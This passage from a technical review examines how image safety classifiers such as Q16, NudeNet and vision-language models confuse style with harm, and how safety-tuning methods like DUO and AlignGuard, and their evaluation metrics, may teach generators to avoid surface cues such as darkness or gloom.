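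This is direct evidence about the second link, from labels to models, because the style changed while the harmful content stayed roughly the same. It is also a rare test of Q16 on restyled copies of the same images. But the sample is very small, and the classifiers had got every original right, so any alteration could only lower accuracy, even if it just added noise.

The experiment also left out harmless images, so it can't show whether the classifiers treat a painted style as a sign of safety or simply fail to recognize a painted knife. Redrawing the images as photographs with the same software would show how much of the effect comes from the redrawing itself.

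### What retraining changed

Qu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA on 80% of their dataset, real and generated images together, and called the result PerspectiveVision. On the remaining 20%, it had an F1 score of 0.844, compared with 0.717 for GPT-4V. A simpler classifier they trained on CLIP's vectors scored slightly higher, at 0.859.

The simpler classifier did much worse on other data. It scored only 0.365 on SMID's photographs, which Q16 learned from, while PerspectiveVision scored 0.557 and GPT-4V 0.532. Training on both kinds of image evidently doesn't guarantee that a classifier will work on a new set of photographs. On 800 images from several generators, PerspectiveVision scored 0.675 and GPT-4V 0.577.

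The other three outside datasets are less useful for comparing classifiers. Judging by the team's descriptions, they contain only unsafe images, so a classifier that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

The team credits the generated training images for PerspectiveVision's improvement on generated images. That is plausible, but the study has no version trained on the real images alone, and LLaVA already scored higher on generated images than on real ones before the extra training. Retraining improved accuracy, but its effect on the reliance on style is unknown because the team did not repeat the oil-painting test with PerspectiveVision.

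### Harmless art flagged as unsafe

A safety classifier can err on art by missing harmful content or by flagging harmless content. Whether flagging a painted nude is an error depends partly on policy. UnsafeBench's rule makes such a painting unsafe, whereas *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) treats all artistic nudity as safe.

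Riccio and colleagues tested three classifiers on art and pornography. An artists' rights group supplied 143 artworks that online platforms had censored. The team also used 3,173 nudes from WikiArt and 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit.

| Classifier | Censored art flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 47.9% | 35.8% | 94.7% |
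| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 72.2% |

Private Detector made the fewest errors on art, but it missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so it seems to flag nudity less readily in general. All three classifiers flagged the censored art more often than the WikiArt nudes. Realism may be one reason, because 67% of the censored works are photographs or photorealistic drawings. Selection may be another, since all of these works had already been censored once.

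The results also varied by artist. All three classifiers flagged 81 of the WikiArt nudes, including 11 of the 53 by Zinaida Serebriakova but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani. Riccio and colleagues take this as evidence that some styles are more likely to trigger censorship, though the two painters' subjects and poses may differ too. Among the censored artworks, those that all three classifiers flagged tended to show a body near the centre with little else around it.

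The team then retrained the three classifiers, using WikiArt nudes as safe examples and pornography as unsafe ones. The retrained classifiers were more than 95% accurate on new images from these two sources, but each flagged roughly 40% of the censored art. Private Detector flagged about twice as many of these works as it had before retraining.

Riccio and colleagues conclude that visual information alone may not be enough to separate art from pornography. The difficulty may instead come from the training data. If the WikiArt nudes were mostly paintings and the pornography was mostly photographs, medium and label were almost perfectly confounded. A classifier could then do very well by telling paintings from photographs, but it would fail on art that looks photographic. Retraining with photographic art and painted pornography added to the data would test this.

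CLIP did better on the censored art without any retraining. The team compared each image's vector with those of phrases such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Obscene Nudity", and classified the image by the closest matches. With ten phrases, CLIP classified 84.7% of the censored art and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes as safe, and flagged 82.8% of the pornography. The pornographic images it missed mostly showed women in refined poses and lighting. CLIP may therefore have reduced false alarms on art partly by treating an artistic look as a sign of safety, which lets through pornography with the same look.

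### Women in everyday scenes

A safety classifier can also learn to associate harm with a kind of person. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, ran three classifiers on two datasets that they assumed to contain no NSFW images. One dataset contains captioned pictures gathered automatically from the web, and the other, COCO, contains everyday photographs. The table shows how often each classifier wrongly flagged images of women and men.

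| Classifier | Web pictures: women | Web pictures: men | COCO: women | COCO: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's NSFW_Detector | 18.5% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 5.5% | 4.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| NSFW-CNN | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Many of the flagged pictures show women eating, playing sports or posing for a camera. To find out what was triggering NSFW_Detector, Leu and colleagues hid random parts of each image and measured how the score changed. Faces affected the score most in nearly every picture. In one, the score depended on a woman's face even though a man beside her was wearing much less. Stable Diffusion's filter sometimes mistakenly flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts.

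Differences in clothing or pose could explain some of the gap between women and men. The team didn't control for either, and women in web pictures may more often wear revealing clothes or appear in fashion photographs. That might be why NSFW_Detector's error rate for women was much lower on COCO. Still, a woman's face is not evidence of sexual content, so the face results suggest that NSFW_Detector relies on a surface cue. In principle, a generator tuned to lower the detector's score could learn to draw fewer women.

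NSFW_Detector's flagging rate also varied by age, from 12.3% for web pictures of people aged 15 to 29 to 3.5% for those aged 30 to 64. The audit couldn't measure how much harmful material the classifiers missed, because the team avoided collecting NSFW images.

Later results on gender are mixed. On the WikiArt nudes, Riccio and colleagues found that NudeNet flagged 8.3% of images of women and 5.5% of images of men. Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%, respectively, and OpenNSFW2 showed almost no difference. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) used an NSFW detector to compare generated images of men and women, but warned that such detectors tend to flag women more often.

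### What NudeNet detects

The developer notAI-tech used to offer two kinds of model under the name NudeNet, a classifier that judged the whole image and a detector that located body parts. Qu and colleagues tested the classifier, so their oil-painting result may not apply to the detector that most researchers now use.

The documentation for notAI-tech's *NudeNet* lists 18 labels for the current detector, including "face, female", "belly, exposed" and "breast, female, covered". For each body part it finds, the detector returns a label, a confidence score and a box marking the location. It doesn't decide whether the image is unsafe, so researchers have to choose which labels count as unsafe and how confident the detector must be.

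These choices can change the results a great deal. The detector used in *Safe Latent Diffusion* counted only exposed genitalia, but *SHIFT* (2026) also counts an image as inappropriate if it shows exposed feet, armpits or bellies, which would include a picture of someone barefoot on a beach.

*ScaleErasure* (2026) shows how much these milder labels can contribute. Among 1,042 detections in images from an untuned generator, 485 were armpits, 195 were bellies and 31 were feet, together 68% of the total. Female breasts accounted for 283. After the researchers applied UCE, a method for removing concepts from a generator, the total fell to 646. Nearly all of this apparent improvement came from armpits, which fell to 104. Detections of female breasts rose to 303, and those of genitalia rose from three to 22.

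Even when only explicit parts are counted, the detector misses many nude images. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) found that about 99% of the images it flagged contained nudity, but it caught only 50% of the nude images from NudeNet's own data, 51% of those from LAION and 57% of those from Stable Diffusion. Q16 caught 39%, 23% and 6%, respectively. Q16's decline suggests a problem with generated images, but the three sets may also differ in what they show.

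The detector can make many more false alarms on images that show skin without nudity. *VisualErase* (2026) reports many detections in images with no recognizable explicit anatomy. It therefore counts an image as explicit only if LlavaGuard, a vision-language safety classifier, also answers two questions about the image with enough confidence. In a test on 83 images, this stricter rule produced no false alarms and missed four of the 19 explicit images.

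Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, ran NudeNet and LlavaGuard on the same images generated by FLUX.1-dev. With one set of prompts designed to produce nudity, NudeNet flagged 67.9% of the images and LlavaGuard flagged 11.5%. With another set, the figures were 72.2% and 46.8%. After the team modified the generator to avoid nudity, NudeNet still flagged clothed people because of their bare shoulders, midriffs or upper chests. Farashah and colleagues suggest that FLUX's realistic skin texture may make such errors more likely. If so, a more realistic style would raise the measured amount of nudity even if people's clothing stayed the same. But the team didn't vary the realism of the images. The comparison also has no human labels, so some of the gap between the classifiers may be nudity that LlavaGuard missed.

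### Classifiers based on vision-language models

A vision-language model can follow a written policy and consider the whole scene, so it should be able to tell a swimmer from a nude, or a painting of a battle from a photograph of one. Researchers increasingly use such models in place of Q16 and NudeNet. *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), for instance, uses Qwen3-VL-8B to check images for ten kinds of unsafe content. Its stated reason is that the older classifiers cover too few categories, not that they depend on style.

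Newer classifiers can agree with people much more often. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two annotators labelled 400 generated images. Stable Diffusion's filter matched their final labels 59.0% of the time and MultiHeaded 73.5%, while the newer Moderation API reached 89.2%. The comparison doesn't separate images by style, so the remaining errors could be concentrated in paintings or cartoons.

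Written policies can also help deal with disagreements about art. In *SafeVision* (2025), users gave the SafeVision classifier two opposite instructions, one to treat nude art as adult content and the other to treat it as normal. It followed both, while the general-purpose models GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 26B did not. SafeVision can therefore respond to style when a policy makes style relevant, but this test doesn't show whether it can ignore style when the policy doesn't mention it.

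Some vision-language models may also be limited by the component that turns images into vectors. LLaVA, like Q16, uses CLIP for this. *SafetyPairs* (2025) describes how two images can need different safety labels but have similar vectors, which leaves the rest of the model little information to tell them apart. To test for this, the researchers edited images to change only the feature that makes them unsafe, producing about 3,000 images in ten categories.

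These are matched pairs, so they don't test whether a classifier's label changes when only the style changes. Repainting both images in each pair would test that and complete the two-by-two design. No known study has done this with recent vision-language classifiers, so it is unclear whether their better accuracy comes with less dependence on style.

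## Safety tuning on matched images in Direct Unlearning Optimization

One way to keep an image generator from learning to avoid a style instead of harm is to train it on pairs of images that differ in little except the harm. Park and colleagues do this in Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), which makes a generator forget how to draw nudity or violence. They point out that an unsafe image also contains people, scenery and photographic realism, which the generator should still be able to draw.

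DUO tunes the generator with DPO. It classifies an image as harmful or not by the prompt that produced it, so it doesn't use raters. DUO therefore provides no evidence about rater bias, but it is relevant to the later links, where a confound in the pairs can reach the generator.

### Editing the unsafe image

DUO makes its pairs with SDEdit, an image-editing method that partly covers a picture in noise and lets a diffusion model redraw it. For nudity, Park and colleagues first generated an image from the prompt "naked". They took it three quarters of the way through the noising process, then removed the noise while steering towards "dressed" and away from "naked". If NudeNet found no nudity in the first image, or found some in the second, they generated it again. This gave them 256 pairs.

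With Stable Diffusion 1.4's standard noise settings, the original image has a weight of about 0.24 at that point and the noise about 0.97. Enough of the image remains to fix the layout, such as where a woman stands among the trees, but the model has to redraw most of the detail. The two images should therefore match well in composition but less well in texture or fine lighting.

A simpler method is to swap the unsafe word in the prompt and generate a new image, but this can also change the person, pose and background. Some of these changes are random and would average out over many pairs. But with only 64 pairs, a background that appears in half of all images would differ in frequency between the safe and unsafe sets by about 7 percentage points on average, by chance. An edit that keeps the background removes this difference.

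Changes that always go in the same direction are worse, because adding pairs doesn't remove them. In the earlier example of a reward model that scores harm and darkness, darkness accounted for 80% of the score gap when the paired images differed by 2 in darkness. If editing reduced that difference to 0.5, a model trained on the edited pairs would have a weight of 1.6 on harm instead of 0.4. The weight on darkness would still be 0.8, so darkness would contribute 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to the gap of 2, or 20%. Imperfectly matched pairs can therefore still be much better than pairs made by swapping words.

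Park and colleagues support their choice of SDEdit with example images. In their appendix, they vary the number of pairs, the strength of tuning and the random seed, but don't compare generators trained on edited pairs with generators trained on word-swap pairs. The benefit of edited pairs is plausible, but its size is unknown without that comparison.

Editing may also add a surface cue. The safe image is always the edited one, so any texture or colour shift that SDEdit leaves behind predicts the label perfectly. Running the unsafe image through the same process, with "naked" as the prompt both times, would put similar traces in both images.

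### Protecting other images

DPO already includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original generator. In preliminary experiments, Park and colleagues found that this didn't protect unrelated images well enough, so they added a second penalty:

L_prior = ‖ε_original(x_T) − ε_tuned(x_T)‖²

Here x_T is pure noise, and the two ε's are the original and tuned networks' predictions of that noise. The team applied the penalty only to pure noise because a less noisy image would already contain some of the unsafe features that DUO is supposed to remove. Under the strongest tuning, everyday pictures became unrecognizable without the penalty but remained plausible with it.

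The penalty directly protects only the start of generation, when the coarse structure forms. Texture or fine lighting could change later without affecting the penalty.

Direct Unlearning Optimization also does not change the layers that connect the prompt to the image, so that the generator forgets what nudity looks like rather than how to respond to particular words. This makes the quality of the pairs more important, because a generator that learned from them to avoid darkness might do so for every prompt, including harmless ones.

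### Results for nudity and violence

Nearly 90% of the tuned generator's images passed NudeNet's check on prompts chosen to produce nudity. The true share without nudity is probably lower, since NudeNet misses many nude images. NudeNet had also checked the training pairs, so any kind of nudity it misses could have entered the "safe" images and then passed the final test.

Image quality, measured by FID, hardly changed. FID compares generated images with real photographs, and a lower score means they are more alike. It was 13.52 before tuning and 13.65 after tuning with β = 500. The published CLIP score for that setting, 19.88, is probably a misprint, because stronger tuning gave 30.84, close to the original generator's 30.95. Results improved with more pairs, up to about 64, and then levelled off.

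Violence was harder to remove. Park and colleagues divided it into four concepts, trained a small set of added weights for each, and merged them. They used these prompts:

| Unsafe image | Safe image |
|---|---|
| "a man, bleeding" | "a man, in comfort" |
| "a man, suffering" | "a man, enjoying" |
| "a man, with a gun" | "a man, with peace" |
| "horror" | "comfort" |

The tuned generator blocked less violence than nudity. With stronger tuning, FID also worsened more sharply for violence than it did for nudity, going from 13.37 at β = 1000 to 18.28 at β = 500. Park and colleagues suggest that violence is harder to block because it is more abstract and complex.

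Another problem is that the prompts differ in mood. The unsafe prompts mention suffering and "horror", which need not involve violence, while all four safe prompts describe something pleasant. Even if SDEdit preserves the composition perfectly, the paired images will tend to differ in mood as well as violence, so the generator could learn to avoid grim pictures.

The test can't rule this out because it has the same confound. GPT-4o judged whether each image was violent by answering the question Q16 is named after, which asks about anxiety as well as offence and threat. So a gloomy but harmless image could count as violent, while a cheerful image of a man with a gun might not. The nudity results are easier to interpret because both the prompts and the detector concern bare skin more than mood.

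### Separate images in AlignGuard

*AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), first released as SafetyDPO, also uses DPO, but each pair consists of two separately generated images. A language model writes a prompt about one of 723 harmful concepts and then rewrites it as a safe prompt. The generator makes an image from each, and the image from the safe prompt always counts as the better one. The training set has 15,690 pairs of prompts.

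Liu and colleagues describe the paired images as visually close but don't measure how much the images differ in style. Their instructions to the language model are likely to make the pairs differ in mood. They ask for a rewrite "transforming the core idea into a very positive statement" and allow the result to be the opposite of the original. One of their examples of a good unsafe prompt about a gun is set on a darkened table in a moonlit room, while their examples of bad ones include cheerful children with toy guns. Harm, darkness and gloom may therefore already go together in the prompts.

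AlignGuard applies DPO to each pair twice, once with the unsafe prompt and once with the safe prompt. Both terms teach the generator to prefer the safe image, and the safe-prompt term is meant to preserve its response to harmless requests. But if the safe images are usually brighter, both terms reward brightness, and the generator could learn to brighten harmless scenes too.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged fell from 51% to 7% on the test prompts written for the project. On two sets of prompts written by people, it fell from 36% to 11% and from 52% to 16%. These are large reductions, but it isn't clear from them how much came from less harm and how much from a more cheerful style.

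In one suggestive experiment, Liu and colleagues tuned a separate version of the generator for each of seven harm categories and tested every version on all seven. The table shows three of them.

| Tuned on | Hate images flagged | Violent images flagged | Sexual images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 49% | 54% | 54% |
| Hate | 11% | 19% | 11% |
| Violence | 18% | 16% | 18% |
| Sexual content | 18% | 25% | 16% |

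Tuning on hate reduced flagged sexual images more than tuning on sexual content did. Liu and colleagues suggest that the categories overlap, since hate prompts can contain sexual slurs and blood appears in both violence and self-harm. Alternatively, every version may have learned the same positive look from its safe images. Human ratings of mood and lighting would help distinguish the two explanations.

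Liu and colleagues also tried other preferred images. A black image left 21% of outputs flagged and raised FID from 69.8 to 85.4. Placing a warning sign over the unsafe image left 16% flagged, with FID almost unchanged at 70.0. The paired safe image left the fewest outputs flagged, at 7%, with FID at 71.0. A realistic alternative therefore seems to help, but the comparison doesn't show how closely it should match the unsafe image.

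### Safety tuning in 2025 and 2026

Later methods get their training signal from several sources, and some don't use image pairs.

| Method | Source of the safety label | Similarity of the paired images | Aesthetic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUO, 2024 | Prompts, with a NudeNet check for nudity | Safe image edited from the unsafe one | None |
| AlignGuard, 2024 | Prompts from a language model | Separate images from related prompts | None |
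| PSA, 2025 | Preferences of simulated users | Images from an unsafe prompt and its safe rewrite | None |
| SAGE, 2026 | Prompts from a language model | Pairs of prompts, without images | None |
| CePU, 2026 | Prompts | Safe image edited from the unsafe one | None |
| Han and Lee's method, 2026 | NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service | No pairs | LAION aesthetics predictor |

PSA, the method in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, adapts a generator to what each user wants to see. A language model inferred the preferences of 1,000 invented users from details such as age, religion and health. If a user allows violence, the violent image is labelled as preferred for a violent prompt. Reversing the label doesn't separate harm from style. If the violent image is also darker, the generator learns to make violent, dark images for that user and peaceful, bright ones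 for a user who doesn't allow violence.

Patel, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduce CePU, a method for generators that need only a few denoising steps. They trained it and several older methods on the same SDEdit pairs to compare the loss functions. In one generator's images, NudeNet found 3,120 exposed body parts before tuning, 301 after tuning with DUO's loss, 217 with AlignGuard's and 130 with CePU's.

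Patel and colleagues also varied the amount of noise in the edit, which determines how closely the two images match. The noise level made little difference to the number of detections or to how much harmless images changed. An exact match may therefore be unnecessary for removing nudity. But neither measure isolates changes in style, and the experiment didn't include separately generated pairs, which could differ much more.

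*SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) scores the generator's own images during training, using a direction in CLIP's vector space to represent safety. This avoids training a separate model on safe and unsafe images, which removes one way for a confound to enter. But CLIP's vectors also contain information about style, so a change of medium or lighting could still alter an image's safety score.

An aesthetic reward enters safety training directly in the method of Han and Lee (2026), in *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*. They leave the generator unchanged and train a small network to steer it away from unsafe content as the image forms. When the image is complete, the network receives the reward

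r_final = λ_a·A − λ_u·U + λ_v·S

where A is the LAION aesthetic score, U is the unsafe score and S measures how well the image fits the prompt. The λs set how much each one counts. If λ_a were 0.1 and λ_u were 1, for example, a one-point gain in beauty would make up for a rise of 0.1 in the unsafe score.

The aesthetics predictor may score frightening pictures lower, so the steering network could get a higher reward by making an image more pleasant. Other parts of the training limit this effect, including a penalty for moving too far from the image the generator would otherwise have made.

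When Han and Lee removed the whole final reward, the share of unsafe images rose from 19% to 22% on ordinary test prompts, and FID worsened from 15.8 to 18.4. Since this removed all three terms at once, the effect of the aesthetic score alone is unknown. Removing only that term and asking people to compare the mood of the images would show whether it matters.

### What the usual measures miss

Developers commonly evaluate safety-tuned generators with four measures. They measure the unsafe rate on prompts likely to produce harmful images, and usually measure the other three on harmless prompts, often COCO captions of everyday photographs.

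| Measure | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate | Each image with a classifier's idea of harm | Harm in a style the classifier doesn't recognize |
| FID | A large set of generated images with a set of real photographs | Losses in uncommon kinds of harmless image |
| CLIP score | Each image with its prompt | Wrong details in an image that fits the prompt overall |
| LPIPS | Images from the tuned and original generators, made with the same prompt and noise | Whether a change affected harm, style or something else |

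To calculate FID, a network first turns every image into a list of features. If μ is the average of those features and Σ describes how they vary together, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where 1 and 2 stand for the generated and real images, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The formula compares whole collections, so it doesn't check whether any particular image is right. The result also depends on the number of images. Liu and colleagues used 3,000 COCO captions and Park and colleagues used 30,000, which partly explains why their untuned generators scored 69.8 and 13.5. Those figures don't mean that one generator was five times worse.

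DUO lowered the FID of Stable Diffusion 3 from 21.8 to 20.5, so its images became more like the COCO photographs in the features that FID compares. This doesn't prove that tuning preserved the generator's abilities. If those photographs are mostly bright, brightening the output could also lower FID.

LPIPS compares individual images, but its average can hide large changes to a small group of them. Suppose 20 of 1,000 harmless prompts call for dark scenes, and tuning makes all 20 bright. If LPIPS averages 0.6 for those images and 0.05 for the others, the overall average is 0.061, compared with 0.05 if the dark scenes had changed no more than the rest.

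On harmful prompts, LPIPS can rise because tuning removed a weapon, as intended, or because it brightened the scene and left the weapon in place. The unsafe rate can't always distinguish these cases either. Suppose tuning removes the violence from 40 of 100 violent images and only brightens the other 60, and the classifier then flags only 30. The measured unsafe rate is 30%, but the true rate is 60%.

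Combining the measures can catch a generator that has broken down completely. When Liu and colleagues used an older method, UCE, to remove all 723 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.5, only 2% of the images for their own test prompts were flagged as unsafe, but FID reached 245 and the CLIP score fell from 33.5 to 3.1. A generator that merely avoids dark scenes would be much harder to detect because it could still do well on most COCO captions.

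### Harmless content lost in tuning

Asking specific questions about each image can reveal losses that FID and CLIP score miss. In *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested safety-tuned generators with TIFA, a benchmark of 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions. For a prompt about three dogs, one question might be how many dogs the image shows. An AI model answers from the image, and the score is the share of answers that match the prompt.

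| Version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Correct answers | FID | Average unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3% | 17.2 | 67.6% |
| RECE | 74.8% | 17.5 | 18.1% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 73.9% | 21.9 | 59.8% |
| DES | 71.6% | 16.2 | 1.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 63.1% | 20.7 | 0.4% |
| SafeCLIP | 60.1% | 33.4 | 38.1% |
| SAGE | 75.4% | 15.9 | 1.2% |

DES has a better FID than the original generator, and its CLIP score is only one point lower, at 25.5. But its accuracy on questions about food fell from 84.1% to 71.1%. Since most food has nothing unsafe about it, this drop is a clear loss of harmless content.

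Yousaf and colleagues trace such losses to the text encoder, the part of a generator that turns prompts into vectors. DES changes the encoder to steer unsafe prompts away from harm, but this also moves the vectors for harmless prompts closer together, making them harder to tell apart. Their spread fell to 80% of its original value overall and to 68% for food. Categories that lost more spread also tended to lose more accuracy (correlation −0.86). SAGE, the team's own method, adds penalties for reducing the spread and for changing which prompts are similar. It recovered most of the lost accuracy with almost the same unsafe rate as DES.

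The team also tested AlignGuard on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Accuracy fell from 79.1% to 75.9% overall, and from 72.3% to 66.9% for activities, but only from 82.2% to 80.8% for colours. The small loss for colours doesn't rule out a change in style, because the questions concern details named in the prompt. If a prompt asks for a red chair in a kitchen, images of a gloomy kitchen and a sunny one can both score full marks.

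### Varying harm and style separately

Park and colleagues came closer to testing a surface cue directly. After removing violence from the generator, they prompted it for ketchup, tomato sauce and strawberry jam, which are harmless but look like blood. They used LPIPS to compare the results with the original generator's images. DUO changed the images much less than ESD, an older method, but SPM, also older, changed them even less.

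This is a useful check for lost harmless content, but it doesn't test violent images without blood, which a generator that had learned only to avoid red would still produce. LPIPS also doesn't show what changed in the food. The ketchup could have turned brown or moved to another part of the table.

The two-by-two test of harm and style would use prompts for a stabbing in a sunny park, a stabbing in a dark alley, a picnic in the same park and an empty alley at night. People would judge whether each image shows a stabbing and whether it has the lighting the prompt requested.

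The balance of bright and dark test prompts matters. Suppose one tuned generator still shows the stabbing in 10% of images of both the dark alley and the bright park, while another shows it in 10% of the alley images and 70% of the park images. If 90% of the test prompts describe dark scenes, the overall rates are 10% and 16%, which look fairly similar. With equal numbers of bright and dark prompts, they are 10% and 40%.

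For DUO's violence tuning, mood would be a better property to vary than lighting, because the safe prompts all describe something pleasant. Researchers could generate images of a smiling man threatening someone with a gun and of a runner in pain at the end of a race.
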